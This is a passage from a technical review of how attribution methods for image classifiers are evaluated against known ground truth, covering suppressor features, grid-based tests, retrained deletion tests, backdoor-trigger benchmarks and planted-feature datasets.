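Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend the benchmarks' choice of ground truth in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (earlier titled *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*; revised April 2026). They propose the statistical association property, which an attribution method has if every feature it gives a non-zero score is associated with the label. In their view, people rely on this property whenever they use attributions to check a model, make a scientific discovery or decide what to change in the world. If a method lacks it, a doctor might reject a good model because the method highlights a feature the doctor knows has nothing to do with the disease.

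Their hiring example is especially persuasive. A high score for sex may look like evidence of discrimination, although the model may be using it to remove the influence of sex from another feature. In the two-feature case, let $d$ be the part of an applicant's test result that depends on the protected attribute rather than on ability. The output $x_1-x_2$ is independent of $d$. If an auditor removed $x_2$ because of its high score and the model had to rely on $x_1$, the output would have a correlation of 0.71 with $d$, which is the dependence the auditor wanted to prevent.

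Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposite position, that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations. They also object that a ground truth defined without reference to the model may not match what the model does.

The two sides disagree about features such as $x_2$, which the model needs but which have no association with the label. They agree about most spurious cues. For example, the timestamp on the cancer centre's X-rays is associated with the label, so a method can highlight it and still have the statistical association property.

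Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" such a feature, since the model's output is independent of it. They also write that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the output in a case like this one. That is true if the noise itself changes, because $x_1$ then changes by the same amount. But the output does change if only the value that the model receives for $x_2$ changes, as with the broken sensor, and someone who maintains the system needs to know that.

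The right ground truth therefore depends on the practical question:

| Question | Answer for $x_2$ | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model make more errors if the sensor for $x_2$ breaks? | Yes | Model ground truth |
| Can a hospital stop measuring $x_2$ without losing accuracy? | No | Model ground truth |
| Is $x_2$ by itself a sign of the disease? | No | Data ground truth |
| Would changing $x_2$ in a patient cure the disease? | No | Cause and effect |

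Answering the last question requires more than a statistical association. The marker $x_1$ is associated with the disease because the disease changes the marker, so lowering the marker wouldn't cure anyone. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their property as necessary but not sufficient. They also accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. In the 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues likewise accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output may help with debugging, and suggest keeping only the features that pass both tests. This would keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$, which suits a scientist but would hide the sensor problem from a developer. Reporting the two results separately would give the scientist and the developer what they each need.

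The statistical association property can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. In the XOR task, each pixel of the T is brighter in half of the images of each class and darker in the other half, so the pixel alone provides no information about the class. If a feature must be associated with the label by itself, no pixel in these images is important, even though the shapes determine the class.

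Clark and colleagues nevertheless count the pixels of both shapes as important. They claim that this agrees with the 2021 definition, but it doesn't, because under that definition each feature is judged on its own. Their own wording is broader and also covers features associated with the label "by construction". This includes the shapes and excludes the suppressors, but applying it requires knowing how the data were generated, which is easy for tetrominoes but rarely possible for real-world data.

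### Correcting an explanation with the training data

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to remove suppressors from the explanations of neural networks. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around the input. It then gives more weight to training examples that are close to the input, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y$ across those examples:

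$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate when there are few examples. In the two-feature case, if $\lambda=0$ and all examples have equal weight, the method gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

Gjølbye and colleagues present a small XOR example in which the suppressor's score is exactly zero. They state that this holds for any weighting that depends only on the distance from the input, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and a narrow weighting changes them. In the two-feature case, suppose that $z$ is also normally distributed and that the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $h$ around the input. The ratio of the scores is then

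$$\frac{a_2}{a_1}=-\frac{1}{1+h^2}.$$

PatternLocal removes less of the suppressor's score as the explanation becomes more local. At $h=3$ the suppressor gets a tenth of the informative feature's score, with the opposite sign, and at $h=1$ it gets half. As $h$ shrinks further, the scores approach LIME's original weights because the examples are too close together to reveal the shared noise.

The correction can also create another kind of false positive. If we add a third feature, $x_3=z$, that the model ignores, PatternLocal with equal weights gives it the same score as $x_1$ because it varies exactly with the output. For the same reason, a network that detected cancer only from the tumour could appear to rely on the timestamp. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that their method stays faithful to the model because it uses the linear model's output instead of the true label, but a feature can vary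 with that output without affecting it.

On the tetromino images, PatternLocal beat all the other methods on XOR and on moving shapes with independent noise. For moving shapes on blurred backgrounds, it did better than the other attribution methods but no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal's settings by comparing its maps with the correct ones. They tuned LIME the same way, but it had fewer settings to adjust, and several other methods had none.

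Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal placed only 3.1% of its attribution on the lesions, compared with 2.9% for LIME, 4.4% for the Laplace filter and 10.6% for Integrated Gradients. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole superpixels, which limits how closely their maps can follow a lesion. But when they kept only the parts of each map that scored above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance, so its ranking depends on whether a user looks at the whole map or only its highest-scoring parts.

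PatternLocal also needs training images that are aligned, so that the same region shows roughly the same thing in each one. Brain scans mostly meet this condition, but Gjølbye and colleagues warn that natural photographs may not.

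## Can ground truth be built for models trained on natural photographs?

Benchmarks built from watermarks, rendered scenes and tetrominoes have known answers because researchers designed the images. For a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which nobody designed, researchers have to get a known answer by changing the layout of the input, the wiring of the network, or its weights.

| Test | What the researchers change | What they then know |
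|---|---|---|
| GridPG | Input layout | Where the evidence for a class should be, though not for certain |
| DiPart | Input layout and the last step of the wiring | Pixels far from the chosen photograph cannot matter |
| DiFull | Input layout and wiring | Three of the four photographs cannot matter |
| In-domain deletion | Weights, by further training | How far the class score falls when one patch is missing |
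| Implanted trigger | Weights, by training on altered images | One cause of a wrong answer |

### Four photographs in one input

The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which dates from 2021, joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and gives the grid to the network as one picture. A map for the class in one cell should highlight that cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, the score for cell $i$ is

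$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\in\text{grid}}A^+(p)}.$$

On GridPG's grid of four photographs, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map 0.25. GridPG uses only photographs that the network classifies individually with at least 99% confidence, so each cell probably contains little evidence for the other three classes. But the network processes the whole grid, and any cell can affect any class score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* shows a grid with two breeds of dog, in which the second dog affects the score for the first dog's breed because the two have similar details. A map that highlights both dogs is then correct, but it gets a lower GridPG score.

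The same paper therefore proposes DiFull and DiPart, which change the wiring. A convolutional classifier turns a picture into a coarse grid of positions, with a list of detected patterns $F_p$ at each position $p$. It then applies a classifier $h_c$ for class $c$ at each position and averages the results. Let $x_1$ to $x_4$ be the four photographs, $P$ all the positions, and $P_1$ the positions above $x_1$. The score for the class of $x_1$ is then

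$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{GridPG:}\quad & \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}h_c\big(F_p(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)\big)\\
\text{DiPart:}\quad & \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p\in P_1}h_c\big(F_p(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)\big)\\
\text{DiFull:}\quad & \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p\in P_1}h_c\big(F_p(x_1)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

DiPart averages only over the positions above the chosen photograph. The neighbouring photographs can still have some influence, because the area of the picture that each position takes in may cross the border. DiFull also passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately. Photographs $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ then no longer appear in the formula, so altering them cannot change the score. The gradient, the Shapley value and the effect of removal often disagree elsewhere, but here they all give the pixels of these photographs exactly zero, so any nonzero attribution to them is an error.

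In both disconnected tests, the bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one. If both show zebras and the score depends only on the top left one, a method that just detects zebras will wrongly highlight the bottom right one too.

### Which methods highlight the disconnected photographs

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests from two convolutional networks to seven. The gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all scored nearly perfectly on DiFull. These methods were bound to score well because they give disconnected pixels, whose gradient is zero, no attribution. A map of random numbers would score equally well if it were set to zero wherever the gradient is zero. Guided Backpropagation passes even though its maps barely changed when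 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, because the test can't measure the quality of attributions inside the right cell.

Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than on GridPG because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It weights each pattern detector by the average of its gradients over the whole grid, so a detector that matters in the top left also highlights the bottom right. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, didn't have this problem.

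RISE, which uses random masks, performed poorly in every test. Rao and colleagues explain that a pixel outside the right cell gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels inside that cell. More masks would not fully solve this, because RISE scores a pixel by the average class score when that pixel is visible. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the overall average instead of zero.

LRP had the best GridPG scores, but only when it gave enough extra weight to positive contributions. When the constant that sets this weight was 0.01 or less, the maps were poor, especially at the input, while larger values gave high scores throughout the network. Rao and colleagues suspect that ignoring the negative contributions simply carries the pattern of the last layer back to the pixels, leaving out part of the computation. They also show that rewriting a network without changing the function it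 computes can make LRP give high scores to pixels with no influence on the output. LRP's good result on DiFull therefore holds for the usual way of writing the network.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did little better than chance on GridPG when applied to the pixels. They did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer, where researchers normally use Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM itself did badly when Rao and colleagues applied it to the pixels. Much of its apparent lead therefore came from explaining only the final step of the network.

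Rao and colleagues call this agreement surprising, but for five of their seven networks it follows from algebra. In those networks, averaging comes directly after the last convolutional layer. If detector $k$ has the value $A^k_p$ at position $p$ and the weight $w_k$ for the class, the class score (apart from a constant) is

$$S=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}\sum_k w_kA^k_p.$$

The gradient for detector $k$ is $w_k/|P|$ at every position, so averaging it over positions leaves it unchanged. Gradient × Input, summed over the detectors, gives each position $\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_k w_kA^k_p$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same values. Grad-CAM does too, except that it drops negative values, which GridPG ignores anyway. Only the two VGG networks, which have further layers before the output, provide independent evidence that the methods agree.

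The algebra also limits what can be concluded from Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull. In an ordinary network of this kind, every position counts equally, so both zebras would affect the score. The failure would matter for a network that has learned to rely on one fixed part of the image, the practical case that Rao and colleagues mention.

They also found that blurring the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients raised their GridPG scores considerably. On VGG19, a blur 257 pixels wide brought them above Grad-CAM at the last layer. Song and colleagues had shown that blurring can raise scores in Remove and Retrain without adding information about the network, but here the gain has a better reason, which is that nearby positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose that one cell has scores of 5 and −4 and another has 4 and −5. Before blurring, the first cell has 5/9 of the positive attribution. If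 blurring averages the two scores in each cell, the cells get 0.5 and −0.5, and the first has all of it. Blurring a map of pure noise would not favour the correct cell. But blurring didn't help Gradient × Input on ResNet-18 or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the values between layers, so its usefulness depends on how the network was built.

### Grids and transformers since 2025

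Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. DiPart would not work well on them, because every position in a transformer can use information from the whole grid, so taking the output from one corner would not rule out influence from the rest of the grid. DiFull would still work if each photograph went through the transformer separately.

Researchers have meanwhile used the simpler GridPG. *How to Probe* (2025) applies it in its original form to ImageNet models and includes explanation methods made for transformers. *DAVE* (2026) also reports GridPG scores for vision transformers, but describes the measure as whether the highest-scoring location falls inside the object. This is a different test, since a map could have its highest-scoring location on the object and most of its attribution elsewhere, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

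*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) seeks cases where the photograph's true contribution is known to be zero by changing the question instead of the model's wiring. It pairs photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", which a model can answer without the image. Its attribution method uses transcoders, small networks that imitate a layer of the larger model in a more readable form. Blanking the highest-scoring image patches hardly changed the probability of the answer. This confirms that those patches didn't matter, but it doesn't show that the method gave them little attribution. Every map has some highest-scoring patches, and if the model ignored the photograph, blanking any others would have made no difference either. A more direct test would compare the photograph's total attribution for visual and non-visual questions.

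### Training a network to expect missing patches

Hesse and colleagues brought the single-deletion test from FunnyBirds to ImageNet. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, blank one patch at a time, and record how far the raw class score falls. The in-domain single-deletion score is the average rank correlation between these 16 drops and the map's total attribution in each patch. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about 0.

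A photograph with a blank square is out of distribution for an ordinary network. Hesse and colleagues therefore train each network for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data), with one randomly chosen patch blanked in half of the images. The test compares the intact photograph with each of its 16 damaged versions, so intact and damaged images are equally common in testing, as they are in training. The position of the blank patch is independent of the class, whereas in Remove and Retrain the deleted area may have the shape of the object and so reveal the class. The same retrained network can be used for every attribution method.

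The evaluation covered 23 methods, counting variants and two networks with built-in explanations. It used more than 11 networks, including ResNets and VGGs of several depths and a vision transformer. The table gives results for ResNet-50. The first column comes from the older test that deletes more and more of the picture. Its figures aren't correlations and are comparable only with each other.

| Method | Gradual deletion, original network | One patch, original network | One patch, retrained network |
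|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baselines | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM clearly leads on the original network but falls slightly behind Integrated Gradients with random baselines after the extra training. Hesse and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar images had distorted the earlier results. But the extra training also made the network less dependent on single patches, which is the behaviour the score measures. When Hesse and colleagues blanked the patch whose removal did the most damage, the original ResNet-50 classified 41.9% of the photographs correctly and the retrained one 54.0%.

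On intact photographs the two versions were very similar. Accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It is therefore reasonable to expect a good method for one version to be good for the other, although the drops were measured on the retrained version.

The rankings changed little when patches were blanked with random pixels or a strong blur instead of a uniform colour and the network was retrained to match. Their correlations with the original ranking were 0.99 for random pixels and 0.96 for blur. Results from deletion tests without retraining have often depended on the replacement value, and this stability suggests that this was largely because the network had not been trained on such images.

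Signs also mattered, since taking absolute values cut the score of Integrated Gradients with random baselines from 0.255 to 0.125. Blanking a patch that counts against the class raises the class score, and a map without negative values can't show this. Gradual deletion had favoured absolute values, but signed values scored better for several methods when Hesse and colleagues computed a new map after each deletion. A map's signs seem reliable only for pictures close to the one it explains.

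### Low scores and sturdy networks

A correlation of 0.255 is low, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that attribution methods need to become more correct. As with the bird parts, nearly equal drops may partly explain the low correlation, since several of the 16 patches may contain only sky or grass. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

BagNet, which also had the best overall score on FunnyBirds, reached 0.797, far above everything else. It adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, so the total evidence in a patch is close to the drop in the network's output when that patch is removed.

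The method rankings were fairly similar for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Scores were highest for VGG-16 and lowest for the transformer, and they fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. Hesse and colleagues interpret such differences as differences in how correctly methods can explain a network, but the accuracy figures suggest another explanation. After the extra training, losing the worst patch lowered accuracy by about 26 points for VGG-16, 23 for ResNet-50 and 18 for ViT-B/16. Among the ResNets, it lowered accuracy by 27 points with 18 layers and 21 with 152. The networks with lower scores are mostly those less affected by a missing patch, so their drops are probably smaller and harder to rank.

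*HiLRP* (2026) reports an extreme form of this problem with 15 methods on ten networks. Removing a highlighted region barely changes the class score in modern vision transformers, because they still classify well when parts of the image are missing. So Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used deletion measure, couldn't separate good methods from bad ones. *HiLRP* judges "good" by the Pointing Game, which checks whether the brightest point falls on the object. But if the transformer doesn't depend on the highlighted region, the weak response to deletion may be a correct finding about the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers. Its localisation test uses the rectangle around the object as the target. Both papers extend the comparison to current architectures, but an object's position isn't ground truth about the model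 for either a transformer or a ResNet.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt the retraining idea to larger deletions. They train the network further on images with up to a share $\beta$ of the input masked at random, and never remove more than that share in the test. If $s$ of the $n$ pixels count as the explanation, the test removes a random fraction

$$\alpha=\min\!\Big(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

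of those $s$ pixels, where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction that the experimenter would otherwise choose. For example, let $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha_0=0.5$, and let the explanation cover a quarter of the picture. Removing half of it would delete 12.5% of all the pixels, so the cap lowers $\alpha$ to 0.4. The test images still differ somewhat from the training images, since the missing pixels are concentrated in the highlighted area instead of being scattered over the picture.

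To check their metric, Zheng and colleagues replace more and more of an attribution method's output with random errors, creating a series of methods in a known order of quality. They report that F-Fidelity recovers this order better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. This is a sensible test of whether a metric detects noise, but it is weaker evidence that the metric can rank two different methods, whose errors are unlikely to look like random noise. Caution is also warranted because Duan and colleagues found that ROAD, another attempt to make deletion tests consistent, did no better than simple baselines on more varied networks and datasets.

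### A trigger with a known effect

An attacker can secretly train a backdoor into a network, so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in a picture. To do this, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels. The network still classifies ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues also planted artefacts and changed labels, but the labels in their main experiment were random, so their network had no natural task left.

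Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, test nine methods on backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They add the trigger to a copy of a clean photograph and compute an attribution map for the attacker's class on that copy. Then they replace the copy's highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph. If those pixels cover the trigger, the network should return to its prediction for the clean photograph. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-scoring ones.

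The two pictures differ only in the trigger, so the trigger must have caused any difference between the outputs, whatever the network learned. But some of the trigger's pixels may not matter. Suppose a trigger has 100 pixels and the backdoor stops working once any 30 of them are gone. If a map marks only 30 of them, removing those pixels restores the original answer, yet the map's recall is 0.3. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven methods on 36 networks with triggers of different colours, shapes, textures, positions and sizes. Six methods failed to highlight the whole trigger, which is an error only if the networks used all of it.

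Gradient-based methods, including the Integrated Gradients family, generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, whose coarser maps are at a disadvantage when the target is a pattern of individual pixels. Plain gradient methods did best on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, while the Integrated Gradients family did best on traffic signs and varied least between datasets. More visible triggers were not easier to find. The results are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose settings for each group of methods, such as absolute values for plain gradients, before ranking them.

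The test also depends on how fragile the trigger is. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of their experiments with invisible triggers because replacing random pixels disabled the triggers, so even a worthless attribution map would have passed.

Researchers can also vary the share of training images that carry a watermark, to test whether attribution follows the network's growing reliance on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) does this with photographs of horses and zebras, using the watermark as a cue for "zebra", and ranks the watermark among 12 image segments by average attribution. As the share of watermarked training images rose from 25%, the gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean photographs grew from 3.6 to 50 points, where the network classified every clean photograph as a horse. The watermark's average rank only moved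 from about 2.3 to 1.5. The maps therefore highlighted the watermark while it still had little effect on accuracy, but its rank changed little as that effect grew. However, the watermark may already have had a large effect on the class scores at 25% without changing many answers, because the network could still recognise the animals.

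## Do results on planted features carry over to naturally trained models?

Yang and Kim concede that a method that scores well on their benchmark, BAM, may still produce wrong maps for real photographs. But they regard BAM as an easy test and argue that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. They add that BAM's metrics check properties that a method should have on any dataset, such as giving less attribution to less important features. However, a method that has such a property on images with pasted dogs may not have it on X-rays.

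On this argument, a failure is much more informative than a pass. Suppose we give ten methods an easy test and a hard one, and no method can pass the hard test without passing the easy one. Eight pass the easy test and two pass the hard one. Any method that fails the easy test will also fail the hard one, but passing the easy test raises a method's chance of passing the hard one only from 20% to 25%.

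These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if planted features are easier to attribute than natural ones in every respect. If a planted test is harder in even one respect, a method can fail it and still work well on photographs.

### Failures caused by the test

Some planted features are harder to show on a map than most natural ones. Zhou and colleagues tested whether maps could show features such as a blurred border or the absence of a watermark. A method that can't show either might still find a tumour, which is present and visible. A method may also fail on BAM's tuned dog only because the network's gradients are erratic on such an unfamiliar image, though they may be stable on ordinary photographs.

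The weight-randomisation test may also have failed some methods unfairly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks used in the test introduced a form of confounding. Using simple tasks they designed, they show that some of the original conclusions may reflect the choice of tasks rather than faults in the methods.

A task could have this effect if, for example, its images are white digits on a black background, with black stored as zero. A trained network responds to the digit, and so does a network with random weights, because the rest of the image is all zeros. Gradient × Input will highlight the digit for both networks, so the two maps will look alike even if each is a correct account of its network. The same method might give two very different maps for a photograph that fills the whole frame.

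### Passes that depend on a black background

A black background can also make a method look better than it is. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built images of 64 × 64 pixels, each with up to three white objects at random positions on black. The objects are a letter, a box of 10 × 10 pixels and a box of 4 × 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, so there are twelve kinds of image.

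The researchers then chose a rule that sets the label, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. They used seven rules:

| Type of rule | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object decides | 2 | The label is 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Two objects decide together | 1 | The label is 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| One object decides which other object counts | 4 | With the small box present, the label depends on the large box; without it, the label depends on the letter |

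The network was almost perfectly accurate when tested on new images of every kind. Some kinds differ by a single object, so this test also shows which objects change the network's answer, using only in-distribution images. Many of the benchmarks described earlier lack a check this good.

The main metric is the share of attribution on the objects that matter under the rule. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar count a share above 0.5 as a success, and they also measure the share on irrelevant objects. The 0.5 threshold is stricter than it sounds because the large box covers only 100 of 4,096 pixels, or 2.4% of the image. To reach it, a method has to give the box a share of attribution about twenty times its share of the area.

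When one object decided the label, most methods averaged more than 0.5, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. The background may explain much of this difference. As with *AttributionLab*'s dark grey background, methods that multiply by the pixel values get the background right automatically if black is stored as zero or serves as their baseline. The four weaker methods don't multiply by the pixel values, so any noise in their maps can spread over the 90% or more of the image that is empty.

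The researchers then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and repeated the experiments with the same task, letters and boxes. Every method now scored far below 0.5 on the kind of image where it did worst, even when a single object decided the label. Methods that multiply by the pixel values no longer automatically gave the background zero attribution, as they had when it was black. The networks may also have begun to use pixels just outside the boxes to detect them, in which case some attribution to the background was correct. Either way, good scores on a black background didn't carry over to a photographic one.

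### When the answer depends on two objects

The dog in BAM and the watermark in Zhou and colleagues' work are both single cues. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar report that their results for single cues roughly agree with BAM's, but that all the methods did worse when the label depended on more than one object. The best methods (Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT) barely reached an average of 0.5. Across all five complex rules, the only method to succeed on every kind of image was one variant of LRP, and only on the rule that required both boxes to be present.

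Scores also varied a lot within a single rule. Under one rule, the small box decides the label if the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. Most methods succeeded on images with the small box but no large box, where they had to highlight the letter. All of them failed on images with the large box. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't work out the rule from its maps.

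Some of these failures may reflect different definitions of importance. For example, under the rule in the last row of the table, an image with both boxes and the letter B has the label 1. The benchmark counts both boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But if the small box is removed, the letter determines the label, and B also gives 1, so the answer stays the same. A single-deletion test would therefore give the small box no importance. The Shapley value also includes cases where the small box is already missing and the letter matters, so it may correctly give the letter some credit.

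This explanation doesn't apply to the simple rules. If only the large box counts, the letter is irrelevant whatever other objects are present. Even then, the share of attribution on the relevant object fell as more objects appeared, and the share on irrelevant ones rose. The trend also held for two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. It matters for photographs, which usually contain many objects.

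Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar conclude that their benchmark gives a rough upper bound on how well a method will do in more complicated settings. That is reasonable as a claim about difficulty, but not as a claim about the score, because the score also depends on the size of the object. If the relevant object fills 40% of a photograph, a uniform map puts 40% of its attribution on the object, far more than it would put on a small white box.

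### A digit that can appear in two places

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested input gradients on both planted and natural features. They asked whether the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the network's prediction.

Each image in the planted dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or bottom. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

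The researchers then made a second version in which the digit was always at the top. The gradient maps for this version highlighted the digit but not the pattern. The network design, the digits and the pattern were the same in both versions, so the variable position must have caused the earlier failure. Shah and colleagues call this failure feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images.

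A simple example shows how leakage arises. Let the input be ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is the label $y$, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are 0. A model that adds up the first five numbers is always right:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5=y.$$

Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the last five, which never contain the label. The gradient correctly rules out the last five, but it can't identify which of the first five contains the label in a given example.

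Shah and colleagues prove that a nonlinear network need not do better, even though its gradient can differ from one input to the next. They study an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If training converges, it leads to a solution that separates the two classes by the largest possible margin. At least one such solution has gradients of equal size in every block that can hold the signal, and zero in the others. The theorem only shows that this solution exists, but real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

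The gradient is still correct, because it describes only how the output would change if an input changed, and raising $x_2$ would change the output even if the label is in $x_4$. The mistake is to interpret sensitivity to a position as reliance on the value currently there. In this example, Gradient × Input would assign $y$ to the correct position and 0 to every other.

Many planted features appear in the same place in every image. The captions used to test TCAV were always at the bottom of the photograph, and Zhou and colleagues kept their watermark inside a fixed rectangle. A gradient map that highlights such a feature may reflect where the feature always appears rather than where it is in the particular image. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so passing a test with a fixed watermark is weak evidence that a method can find them.

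How a network was trained also affects its attribution maps. Adversarial training trains a network on images with small changes designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. For networks trained this way, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit, even when it could be in either place. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar likewise found better gradient and SmoothGrad maps for adversarially trained networks when one object decided the label, though all methods still did worse under the complex rules.

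For natural images, Shah and colleagues adapted Remove and Retrain. They kept only the share $k$ of pixels with the largest gradients, blanked the rest, and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the pixels that had the smallest gradients, and compared the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top }k\text{ kept})-\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\text{ kept}).$$

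A random map scores about 0, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful. The table shows results for ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Result for gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | Small fully connected network | Positive |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Small fully connected network | About the same as random for most values of $k$ |
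| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% |

With adversarial training, the scores were positive throughout on SVHN and Fashion MNIST and much better than without it on the other two datasets. Gradient maps were therefore more useful for adversarially trained networks in both the planted and natural results.

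The evidence from real data is weaker because DiffROAR shares two problems with Remove and Retrain. It tests a new network instead of the original one, and its result may depend on how the kept pixels are arranged. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that no test on real data can settle the question without known ground truth, which is why they built BlockMNIST. The agreement also comes from comparing two ways of training a network with only one attribution method, so it doesn't show that a ranking of several methods would carry over.

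### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Rankings change even between natural datasets. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used more than a dozen metrics and 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. On MNIST, most methods beat a random map on nearly every metric. On larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients with many baselines) did well on others.

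The clearest reversal is between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over several reference images and so takes much more computing. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every metric. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that developers should test methods on their own data instead of relying on standard datasets.

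The dataset may not be the only cause of the reversal. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, while the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were ResNets with 20 and 18 layers. Most of the metrics also involve deleting pixels, so they may behave differently on different images. Whatever the cause, if two similar methods can swap ranks between digits and photographs, a small lead on a benchmark of cartoon birds or pasted dogs is a poor basis for choosing a method for medical scans.

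One of the metrics, Impact Coverage, uses a planted feature on a naturally trained network. The experimenter covers part of a photograph with an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make the network change its answer. If $P$ is the set of pixels in the patch and $T$ is an equal number of the highest-scoring pixels, the score is

$$\frac{|T\cap P|}{|T\cup P|}.$$

If the patch covers 500 pixels and 300 of the top 500 lie inside it, the score is 300/700, or 0.43. As with the backdoor triggers, the network may not have needed all of the patch.

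Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP were clearly better than the other methods at finding the patch. But when Gevaert and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with DeepSHAP in more detail on ImageNet, DeepSHAP did much better on two metrics that remove the highest-scoring pixels or segments and measure how the network's output changes. The ranking of these two methods therefore reversed between the planted patch and these tests of natural features, even for the same network. The shape of the patch is a likely reason. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP score whole regions at a time, which suits a compact patch, but the pixels that affect the output for an ordinary photograph may be scattered.

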